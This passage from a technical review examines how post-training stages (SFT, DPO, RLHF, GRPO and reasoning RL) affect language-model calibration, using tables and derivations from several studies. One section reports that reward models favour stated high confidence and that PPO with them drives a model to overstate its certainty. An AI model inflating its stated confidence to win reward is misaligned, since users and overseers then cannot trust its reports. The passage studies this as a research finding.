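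Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The Llama models were also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers less varied than sampling from the models' actual probabilities would.

### When later stages make answers more factual

Post-training can damage a model's calibration while making its answers more truthful, and GPT-4 is an early example. OpenAI reported that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF.

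In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. They asked its SFT, DPO and reasoning RL checkpoints for biographies of 500 people, split the answers into individual claims, and checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The percentages exclude biographies the model declined to write.

| Stage checkpoint | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
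|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| After reasoning RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The model became more accurate largely by writing fewer biographies. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 after SFT to 6,200 after DPO and 4,500 after reasoning RL, while supported claims rose slightly. If the model had refused at random, both would have fallen in similar proportions, so it seems to have refused mainly when it had learned little about the person. The later checkpoints may also have written better biographies of the people they covered.

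Accuracy hardly changed on a second test, with 500 entities from fields such as computing, finance and geography. The share of supported claims was 77.9% after SFT, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after reasoning RL, and refusals rose only from 7 to 29. The SFT model already did well on these subjects, so there were fewer answers it should have withheld.

The rise in refusals may come from DPO, which can teach a model to refuse if its training data rank refusals above false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, but later reasoning RL didn't reverse the rise, at least for biographies, which don't have a single checkable answer.

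Becker and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show whether Olmo 3's calibration improved, and they don't contradict the Tülu 3 results, in which DPO and reasoning RL made confident answers less reliable. Huang and colleagues told their post-trained models to reply with only the name of an entity, which discourages refusals. A model could learn to refuse when it has little relevant knowledge and still be overconfident whenever a prompt discourages refusals.

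## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning and preference optimization

Released checkpoints show how calibration changed under one developer's recipe, but the data, the objective and the amount of training all change from one stage to the next. To separate these factors, researchers train copies of the same model and vary one part of the training.

### Instruction tuning on LLaMA-7B

After studying Pythia, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model, on two instruction datasets. The first, Alpaca, is a synthetic set of 52,000 prompts and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The second was 11,000 English exchanges from OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. The researchers cut the two sets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes over the data. In some runs they updated all the model's weights,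 and in others only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. They then measured the ECE of token-probability confidence on next-token prediction, fact completion and MMLU.

Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three tasks. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it most, and OpenAssistant raised it less. LoRA gave a lower ECE than full fine-tuning on every task. With more epochs, LoRA's ECE often rose by only about 0.001, while calibration under full fine-tuning got visibly worse. Accuracy stayed roughly level, so it can't explain the rise in ECE. Most of these results appear only as bar charts, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

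MMLU was a partial exception. After one epoch, the OpenAssistant model and the Alpaca model trained with LoRA were both better calibrated than the original LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the OpenAssistant model improved because it had become better at following instructions, but its ECE rose quickly in the later epochs.

Instruction tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, but when training data is repeated, a low loss is weaker evidence of good calibration. By the third epoch, the model has seen every response twice and can lower the loss by memorizing the responses and assigning them probabilities close to 1. Such probabilities are accurate for the training examples but too high for new text.

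Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters while OpenAssistant's spread out more evenly. But the two sets also differ in authorship, tone and subject, so the experiment doesn't isolate diversity. A cleaner test would compare a varied sample of Alpaca with a repetitive one. LoRA's advantage is ambiguous too, because it may come from changing the model less. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have done as well.

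### RLHF on top of instruction tuning

The researchers then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model. They trained a reward model on responses that GPT-4 had ranked, and used it for three epochs of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. ECE did not rise significantly, and it did not worsen with more epochs.

This conflicts with the common claim that RLHF is what ruins calibration, but not with the GPT-4 plots often cited for it, since they don't separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction tuning.

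The LLaMA experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning alone can harm calibration, but it is a weak test of whether preference optimization does too. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which had limited the damage when used for instruction tuning. They started from a model that three epochs on Alpaca had already made overconfident, and they don't report how far RLHF moved it from there. The theory implies that a small move would distort confidence only a little. In the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which come from a much larger post-training run, confident answers became less reliable after DPO as well as after SFT.

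### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models directly favor responses that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of the responses. High confidence scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. The table shows which responses one Llama 3 reward model preferred before and after the researchers retrained it to correct the bias. The percentages come from the paper's counts of about 3,000 pairs per test.

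| Choice offered to the reward model | Preference measured | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse response, no scores | Better response | 83% | 82% |
| Better response with a high or low score | High score | 97% | 64% |
| Worse response with a high or low score | High score | 94% | 38% |
| Better response with a low score, or worse with a high one | Better response | 48% | 69% |

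The original reward model preferred high confidence almost as strongly in bad responses as in good ones. When the worse response had a high confidence score, the model could no longer identify the better one. Other reward models, including a DPO model used as an implicit reward model, showed the same bias.

To find out whether this bias causes overconfidence, Leng and colleagues ran PPO on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B in four ways:

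- **Plain PPO** used 20,480 ordinary prompts, with no added request for a confidence score.
- **PPO with confidence prompts** used the same prompts, but a quarter of the single-turn ones also asked for a score from 0 to 10. The reward model was the original one.
- **PPO-M** used those confidence prompts with the retrained reward model.
- **PPO-C** kept the original reward model but removed the score from the response before grading it, then adjusted the reward according to the score.

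The next table averages the paper's results over six test sets, each with and without reasoning before the answer. Confidence is the score the model states.

| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: ECE | Mistral: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 0.560 | 58.5% | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| Plain PPO | 59.2% | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.5% | 0.369 | 0.548 |
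| PPO with confidence prompts | 58.8% | 0.403 | 0.522 | 59.6% | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 60.2% | 0.315 | 0.564 | 59.6% | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 |

These averages don't support Leng and colleagues' statement that plain PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC compared with SFT. Plain PPO lowered Llama's ECE and left Mistral's unchanged. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equaled its accuracy plus its ECE and rose from about 94% to 95%. In that case, its ECE fell because its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

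When the training prompts asked for a score, Llama's average confidence reached about 99% on the same assumption. On an object-counting test, its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% and its AUROC is 0.5, so it must have stated full confidence in nearly every answer. Mistral changed much less. The theory predicts the Llama result, because a biased reward can act directly on a stated score only if the model states one during training.

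The cleanest test of the cause compares PPO-M with PPO using confidence prompts, because the two differ only in their reward model. Retraining the reward model lowered ECE from 0.403 to 0.315 in Llama and from 0.373 to 0.299 in Mistral, with no loss of accuracy. A biased reward model can therefore make a language model overstate its confidence. It is less certain how much of the overconfidence in existing chat models this bias explains, because most preference data contains no confidence scores. However, Leng and colleagues found that two released models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, gave top confidence scores to more of their answers than their SFT versions did. Ordinary training might cause this by rewarding assertive wording.

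Neither repair made stated confidence much more informative. AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of the SFT models', so most of the gain in ECE came from lowering confidence generally rather than from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's formula suggests one reason. With r as the reward for the response without its score, r̄ as a running average of such rewards, and s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

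$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

If a response scores one point above average, stating 100% confidence adds a point and stating 0% subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effects reverse. Because the bonus is linear in the stated confidence s, the best report is always 100% or 0%, depending on whether the expected reward is above average. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore has no incentive to state 70%. The adjustment discourages confidence in poor responses, but it isn't a proper scoring rule.

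Leng and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO, starting from a Mistral model that had already gone through DPO. Its ECE, averaged in the same way, was 0.362. Further ordinary DPO on their dataset lowered this to 0.283, and adding their confidence term lowered it to 0.224. More than half of the improvement therefore came without the confidence term, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO always increases overconfidence. The term also improved discrimination, raising AUROC to 0.63, compared with 0.57 after further ordinary DPO alone.

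### Limiting the margin in DPO

The capped version of DPO from Huang and colleagues tests a different cause, the unlimited margin in the loss. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated assistant responses, and capped the margin by replacing βm in the loss with

$$\min(\beta m,\; C), \qquad C = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}.$$

Here H is the entropy of the starting model's first token and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin reaches the ceiling C, the loss stops changing, so the pair no longer affects training. The ceiling is only slightly lower when the starting model was uncertain. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, C is 3.8 at zero entropy and about 3.5 at 0.9 nats, which is roughly the model's average entropy on the test questions.

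Before DPO, the model made 1,615 errors with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95 on the 22,267 factual questions. The number changed little after one epoch of standard DPO but grew by half over eight epochs.

| Epochs of DPO | Standard | With the ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The often-quoted 35% reduction is the best case, reached after eight passes over a small dataset. It makes sense that the ceiling has little effect at first. When βm is 3.8, standard DPO's gradient weight on that pair has already fallen to about one twenty-third of its starting value, and only repeated training pushes many margins that far.

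ECE still rose under the ceiling, though less than under standard DPO. By the end, the capped model made fewer errors above the 0.95 confidence threshold than before DPO, so its growing overconfidence must have been mainly in answers below that threshold.

Other runs suggest that the tie to the starting model matters. A smaller β lets the model move further from it, and after one epoch of standard DPO, confident errors rose from 1,595 with β = 0.2 to 1,630 with β = 0.1 and 1,701 with β = 0.05. ECE rose from 0.370 to 0.377 to 0.389. SimPO, a related method that drops the comparison with the starting model, produced 1,687 confident errors and lowered accuracy to 45.4%. When dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset replaced UltraFeedback, the ceiling reduced confident errors from 1,718 to 1,627. In Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO had not caused runaway margins, the ceiling made practically no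 difference.

A smaller test on 2,000 questions casts doubt on the need for an entropy-dependent ceiling. There were 153 confident errors after standard DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling, and 138 with an entropy-dependent one, only four fewer than with the fixed ceiling.

These numbers warrant the same caution as the paper's other results. The ECE after one epoch with β = 0.1 is 0.282 in one table and 0.377 in another, although both list 1,630 confident errors. For three epochs of standard DPO, one table lists 1,890 confident errors and another lists a percentage that implies about 2,050. The direction of the effect is consistent across the tables, but its exact size is uncertain.

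### Three objectives on the same questions

*Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT, DPO and GRPO on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same 35,000 training examples and 1,600 steps for each. The examples came from the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing. Confidence again comes from the probabilities of answer labels or, for mathematics and trivia, of "Yes" and "No" when the model judges its own answer. The table shows averages over seven tests.

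| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO. AUROC fell under DPO but stayed practically unchanged under GRPO. The abstract nevertheless claims that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The paper's theory predicts that PPO causes overconfidence, but the experiments did not include a PPO run.

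Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in calibration under GRPO, as the paper acknowledges, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. It accounts for less of the improvement under SFT, where ECE fell by 12.9 points while accuracy rose by only 3.8.

The self-evaluation questions show why the objective matters. Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right with probability a, and it says "Yes, this is correct" with probability p. GRPO gave one point for a correct judgment and nothing for an incorrect one. The expected reward is

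$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p),$$

which is a straight line in p. If a is below 0.5 the best p is 0, and if a is above 0.5 the best p is 1. SFT instead minimizes

$$-a\ln p - (1-a)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = a. The same labels therefore teach a calibrated probability under SFT and an all-or-nothing verdict under GRPO.

The TriviaQA results match this closely. The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth-lowest group, both models were right 44% of the time, but the SFT model's confidence was 46% and the GRPO model's was 1%. In the next group up, the SFT model had 64% confidence and 64% accuracy, while the GRPO model had 96% confidence and 67% accuracy. GRPO made the model underconfident in half of its answers and overconfident in most of the rest.

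The DPO comparison is less fair because, for mathematics and trivia, the rejected response in each pair was an empty string. Training on a correct answer paired with no answer does little to teach the model to distinguish correct answers from plausible mistakes. The model's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the SFT run also tests SFT after RL. SFT gave the model usable intermediate levels of confidence. In one application, the model looked up documents only when its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which the starting model looked up documents only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model achieved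 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while looking up documents for 58% of questions.

### Why the results on SFT conflict

*Know When You're Wrong* reached the opposite conclusion about SFT from Zhu and colleagues. Both measured the probabilities of answer labels on multiple-choice questions, so the kind of confidence measured doesn't explain the disagreement, but their experiments differ in almost everything else.

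| | Zhu and colleagues | *Know When You're Wrong* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Model after reinforcement learning |
| Training data | General instructions | Questions like those in the tests |
| Epochs | Three | About one and a half |
| What the model learns to write | Responses by people or another model | Benchmark labels, its own correct answers, and verdicts on its own answers |
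| Effect of SFT on ECE | Usually raised it | Lowered it from 0.163 to 0.034 |

SFT has much more room to improve calibration when the base model starts with an ECE of 0.163 than when it is already well calibrated.

The match between training and test questions probably matters most, and the theoretical case for SFT depends on it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, SFT cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.013 using only ordinary answer labels. Alpaca's responses provide much less information about how often the model is right on an MMLU question. The good result doesn't show that calibration would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because all seven tests came from benchmarks used in training.

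Diversity and repetition in the training data affect how long the loss remains a fair guide. Huang and colleagues point out that the SFT gradient for a token is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. Varied human phrasing keeps many of those probabilities well below 1, because different continuations of similar prompts must share the probability. A uniform dataset has fewer competing continuations, and repeated epochs let the model memorize which one belongs to each prompt. Either can push probabilities towards 1 without making the model better at new questions.

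Facts the base model doesn't know can affect calibration in opposite ways at different points in training. On the first pass, an unfamiliar fact works like a test question, because the loss is high if the model was confident in something else. This fits the earlier finding in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that new knowledge helped calibration. After several passes, the model may have memorized the fact, and the loss then rewards near-certainty about something the model could not have worked out. The model might learn to be just as certain about similar facts it has never seen, though neither of the two SFT experiments tested this.

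Most fine-tuning data contains no information about the model's own mistakes. A human-written response shows what a good answer looks like, but not whether the model would have answered correctly. *Know When You're Wrong* supplied that information for mathematics and trivia by sampling the model's answers, grading them, and training the model to predict the grades. On TriviaQA without documents, this cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 while accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

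## Reasoning models: comparisons of released models and controlled reinforcement learning runs

Released reasoning models tend to state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models, but a controlled run of reasoning RL made a model more confident, even in its wrong answers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since expected calibration error generally fell in both kinds of study, mostly because accuracy rose. The released models also differ from the chat models in ways other than RL.

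### Stated confidence in released models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six test sets and rated their confidence on a ten-level scale. Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models had better calibration scores in 33 of 36 comparisons.

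Two of the test sets contain factual questions, on which reasoning improves accuracy only slightly. The table shows three related models on these sets. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained by SFT on text generated by R1, and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview is the same model after further reasoning RL.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
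|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |

Higher accuracy can't explain the drop in ECE between the first two models. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill used a wider range of levels, though its confidence was rarely below 55%.

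Skywork's extra RL made little difference on these two sets. Skywork's ECE was slightly higher than R1-Distill's on both, but by about as much as R1-Distill's ECE varied when the researchers resampled the questions. On the four sets of exam questions, RL lowered ECE by 0.01 to 0.06 while accuracy rose by two to five points. AUROC rose on four of the six sets and fell on the two mathematics sets. R1-Distill, which had no RL, therefore already had most of the improvement over the chat model.

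The count of 33 is not quite right. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on every score and test set. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so one set of results is probably a copying mistake, which would affect six of the 36 comparisons. R1-Distill also had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094), which lowers the count to 32 if ECE is one of the criteria. The abstract of the conference version by Yoon and colleagues still gives 33.

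In another test of Qwen3, the models chose a verbal confidence label with no number attached. On NonambigQA, thinking lowered ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. This comparison is better controlled because Qwen3 uses the same weights with thinking on or off, so the improvement must come from the reasoning the model does before it answers.

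The reasoning models' low ECE depends partly on the list of levels. When the models wrote a probability directly, the reasoning models had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their chat counterparts in three of the four families (0.306 against 0.217 for GLM-Z1). The list may lower ECE partly because its top level counts as 95%, so no answer can be recorded as certain. The reasoning models' advantage in discrimination remained with directly written probabilities, where their AUROC was higher in all eight comparisons on the factual sets, by 0.05 to 0.15.

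### Exploring alternatives and backtracking

Yoon and colleagues cut off each model's reasoning at each tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as they reasoned, while the chat models' confidence showed no steady improvement and sometimes became less accurate. In one example, R1-Distill was asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. It answered Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

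Longer reasoning isn't always better. Adding "Wait," at the end to make the models continue did not reliably improve calibration.

The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked for a new answer and confidence level. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the text for the versions without hedges and without alternatives.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
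|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy changed by less than a point in the edited versions. Removing alternatives and backtracking made ECE about as bad as removing all the reasoning, so Yoon and colleagues consider these behaviors the main source of good calibration.

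However, removing alternatives and backtracking tends to remove the hedges too. In the paper's example, the original reasoning contains a long, uncertain passage about whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish, Swedish or Norwegian, and the shortened version just associates it with Denmark. Removing the hedges alone raised ECE by 0.067 on both sets, while removing alternatives and backtracking raised it by 0.119 and 0.146, so perhaps only half of the larger increase comes from the lost alternatives.

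GPT-4.1 may also have added information in its rewriting. The original model couldn't recall any Swedish or Norwegian order of that name, but GPT-4.1's version without hedges states that none exists. If GPT-4.1 sometimes drew on its own knowledge, that could help explain why AUROC rose when it removed the hedges.

In a final test, the researchers gave three chat models examples of R1-Distill's reasoning to imitate. ECE fell on both factual sets for all three. GLM-4 improved most, from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. Part of that gain comes from an unfavorable baseline, in which the model gave its confidence in a separate turn. When GLM-4 gave its answer and confidence together, its ECE without the examples was 0.084. Compared with the single-turn results, all the ECEs and the other models' AUROCs still improved, but Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. The examples demonstrate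 both hedging and exploring alternatives, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of either. But it does show that a model can gain much of the benefit without further training.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It found that when R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers without reasoning first, its stated confidence poorly predicts whether the answer is right.

Reasoning can help because it gives the model information about a particular attempt. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance of solving a question, which a model can estimate before it starts, from the chance that the answer it reached is right. Suppose a model solves a question in six of ten attempts. Before reasoning, its best estimate is 60% every time, which is calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model could tell afterwards which attempts had succeeded,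 it could state 100% for those six and 0% for the other four.

### How much of the improvement is accuracy

On harder questions, reasoning models are much more accurate than chat models, so their lower ECE is hard to interpret. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three models on the AIME mathematics competition, two sets of science questions (GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA), and logic puzzles from LiveBench. The models stated their confidence as a percentage.

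The last column of the table again gives accuracy plus ECE as an estimate of average confidence, which is the highest that average confidence could be. Each cell lists the values for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill and Skywork, in that order.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10% → 66% → 51% | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 85% → 90% → 70% |
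| GPQA-Diamond | 39% → 63% → 64% | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 81% → 84% → 81% |
| SuperGPQA | 31% → 48% → 50% | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 76% → 83% → 80% |
| LiveBench reasoning | 43% → 73% → 85% | 0.472 → 0.152 → 0.074 | 90% → 89% → 92% |

R1-Distill's accuracy on AIME was 56 points higher than the chat model's, and its ECE was 51 points lower. Its average confidence seems to have been about five points higher, so the entire improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. R1-Distill was right far more often than the chat model when it was confident, and its confidence was also higher or about the same on the other three tests.

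R1-Distill's confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 on AIME and from 0.603 to 0.798 on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 0.015 on SuperGPQA, the largest of the four tests.

The effect of RL is clearest in a pair of smaller models. DeepCoder-14B is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after reasoning RL on programming problems. On all four tests, its accuracy was higher, by 0.7 to 11 points, and its ECE was lower. The implied average confidence changed by no more than one point on any test, so calibration improved because accuracy rose toward confidence. This fits the theoretical result that a reward based only on correct answers does not favor any level of stated confidence.

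Skywork's AIME result looks different, with a 20-point drop in confidence, but it is hard to trust. Skywork's RL was on mathematics, yet it was 14 points less accurate than R1-Distill on this mathematics competition, while Yoon and colleagues found it more accurate on both of their mathematics sets. A problem with the test, such as solutions being cut off by a length limit, could have lowered both its accuracy and its confidence. On SuperGPQA, Skywork's accuracy rose by two points and its implied confidence fell by three, which is a more plausible estimate of what RL changed.

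The prompt used to ask for confidence affected calibration as much as the choice of model. Zeng and colleagues repeated the same tests with a different prompt, in which they showed the model its solution and asked how likely the solution was to be right. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, while R1-Distill's fell only from 0.240 to 0.193, which shrank the gap between them from 0.51 to 0.10. This may be partly because the second prompt presents the solution as text from the user, which removes the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

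### The fall in "I don't know" answers

The reasoning models in this study were less well calibrated on factual questions. On SimpleQA, ECE was 0.623 for the chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, 0.702 for R1-Distill and 0.624 for Skywork. These scores cover only the questions each model attempted, and the chat model attempted far fewer than the reasoning models. The table shows how many questions each model left unattempted in SimpleQA and in FreshQA, a set of questions about recent facts.

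| Models | Chat model | After SFT on reasoning text | After further reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-32B declined about half the questions, while the reasoning models declined almost none. (DeepSeek's chat model is V3 and its reasoning model is R1, which isn't a direct continuation of V3.)

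Zeng and colleagues split the questions by whether the chat model had attempted them. On the questions it had attempted, all three 32-billion-parameter models were right about 17% of the time. ECE was 0.591 for the chat model, 0.640 for R1-Distill and 0.600 for Skywork, which implies average confidence of 77%, 82% and 77%. R1-Distill was therefore only slightly more overconfident than the chat model, and Skywork hardly differed from the chat model.

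The more serious problem is with the questions that the chat model had declined. R1-Distill was right on 3.7% of these but averaged about 75% confidence, and Skywork was right on 3.2% with about 69% confidence. The reasoning models therefore almost always gave wrong answers with fairly high confidence where the chat model gave none. An ECE that excludes unattempted questions gives the chat model no credit for declining them.

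The fall in unattempted questions came with SFT on reasoning text, before the reasoning RL in these models. This SFT seems to erase the tendency to decline, perhaps because few examples in such data end with "I don't know". R1-Distill's fall could also have another explanation, since it started from a base model and never went through the training that teaches chat models to decline. But two other reasoning models that started from chat models showed the same fall. OpenThinker2-32B left only 43 questions unattempted, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 1,107 for the 70B chat model.

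Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading could still apply indirectly, since R1 went through reasoning RL and R1-Distill learned from R1's outputs. But reasoning RL didn't reduce Olmo 3's refusals to write biographies. The prompt also matters, because Zeng and colleagues asked for the model's "best guess". A model that always answered was following instructions, and the chat models' refusals are more surprising.

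DeepSeek-R1 handled the extra questions better than the smaller models did. It was right on 11% of the questions that V3 had declined, with an average confidence of about 49%, well below the 66% implied on the shared questions. Its SimpleQA ECE was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for V3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that large reasoning models are consistently better calibrated on facts, but their results with a second prompt, which had the models assess a finished answer, contradict this. With that prompt, R1's ECE rose to 0.551, higher than V3's 0.500.

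### A controlled run on Qwen3-8B

The evidence that RL inflates confidence comes from measuring one model during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, rewarding only correct answers. They used the model's non-thinking mode, limited responses to 3,000 tokens, and applied no KL penalty. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and confidence varied less between answers.

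These numbers are difficult to interpret. The overconfidence scores reported with them match the paper's results for token-probability confidence, which Ma and colleagues define as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. But by that definition, a 1,000-token solution in which every token has a probability of 0.99 would have a confidence of only 0.00004, so the researchers must have averaged the token probabilities or included only a few tokens. If they took the geometric mean over the whole solution, the increase means mainly that the wording of the reasoning became more predictable, which can happen even when the model is unsure of its answer.

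The increase also conflicts with the paper's other results. After GRPO, the model answered 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly and had an ECE of 0.370, so its average confidence on them can't have been above 80%. The conflicting results may come from different measures or different questions.

The main results are more useful. The next table averages them over five mathematics tests, before and after GRPO. These averages are recalculated from the individual test results because two of the paper's averages don't match those results. Implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

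| Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 80% → 87% | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 90% → 95% | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE fell for both token-probability confidence and stated confidence. Confidence rose by five to seven points, while accuracy rose by 11. Because higher accuracy can lower ECE on its own, Ma and colleagues also report the positive calibration error, which counts only the confidence bins where the model is overconfident. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token-probability confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

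Under the paper's formula, this score can't be larger than ECE, but after GRPO the score was 0.362 and ECE was 0.263. The researchers may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers. If so, the score could rise because a smaller group of answers became more overconfident, even if overconfidence fell overall.

The fall in AUROC is stronger evidence of harm. The trained model's AUROC was 0.532, so its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A different scoring formula wouldn't change that, and higher accuracy doesn't obviously explain it.

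AUROC doesn't fall in every run. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three tests, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them. In their GRPO runs on two other models, again on mathematics, confidence didn't consistently rise. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy rose from 8% to 14%, while its implied confidence fell from 71% to 69%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 54% to 64%, and its implied confidence from 83% to 86%. The paper doesn't specify which kind of confidence these extra tests used.

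In the GRPO run from *Know When You're Wrong*, ECE also fell as accuracy rose, and AUROC didn't change. So rewarding correctness alone usually improves ECE, while its effects on average confidence and discrimination vary.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

One of the two theoretical reasons Ma and colleagues give for expecting overconfidence is the collapse onto a single response that Korbak and colleagues described for training without a KL penalty. But Ma and colleagues' proof shows that there are other optima, because if a question has two correct responses, any split between them earns the same reward. A model at any of these optima would be right every time, so complete confidence would be calibrated. Overconfidence arises when the model is just as certain on questions it gets wrong, as in the earlier example of a model that couldn't distinguish between questions.

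The other reason is a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, the directions in which training for each moves the model. Training for accuracy shifts probability towards right responses. If the model tends to be more confident in those, the shift also raises its average confidence across its responses to a question. The rate of increase is given by the covariance, over those responses, of confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An overconfident model needs lower confidence to be calibrated, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the two goals move it in opposite directions.

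Their derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, but training for accuracy also moves that target. It raises a at a rate given by the variance of R. If the calibration loss is (c − a)², the full inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, is

$$2(c - a)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \varphi)\bigr].$$

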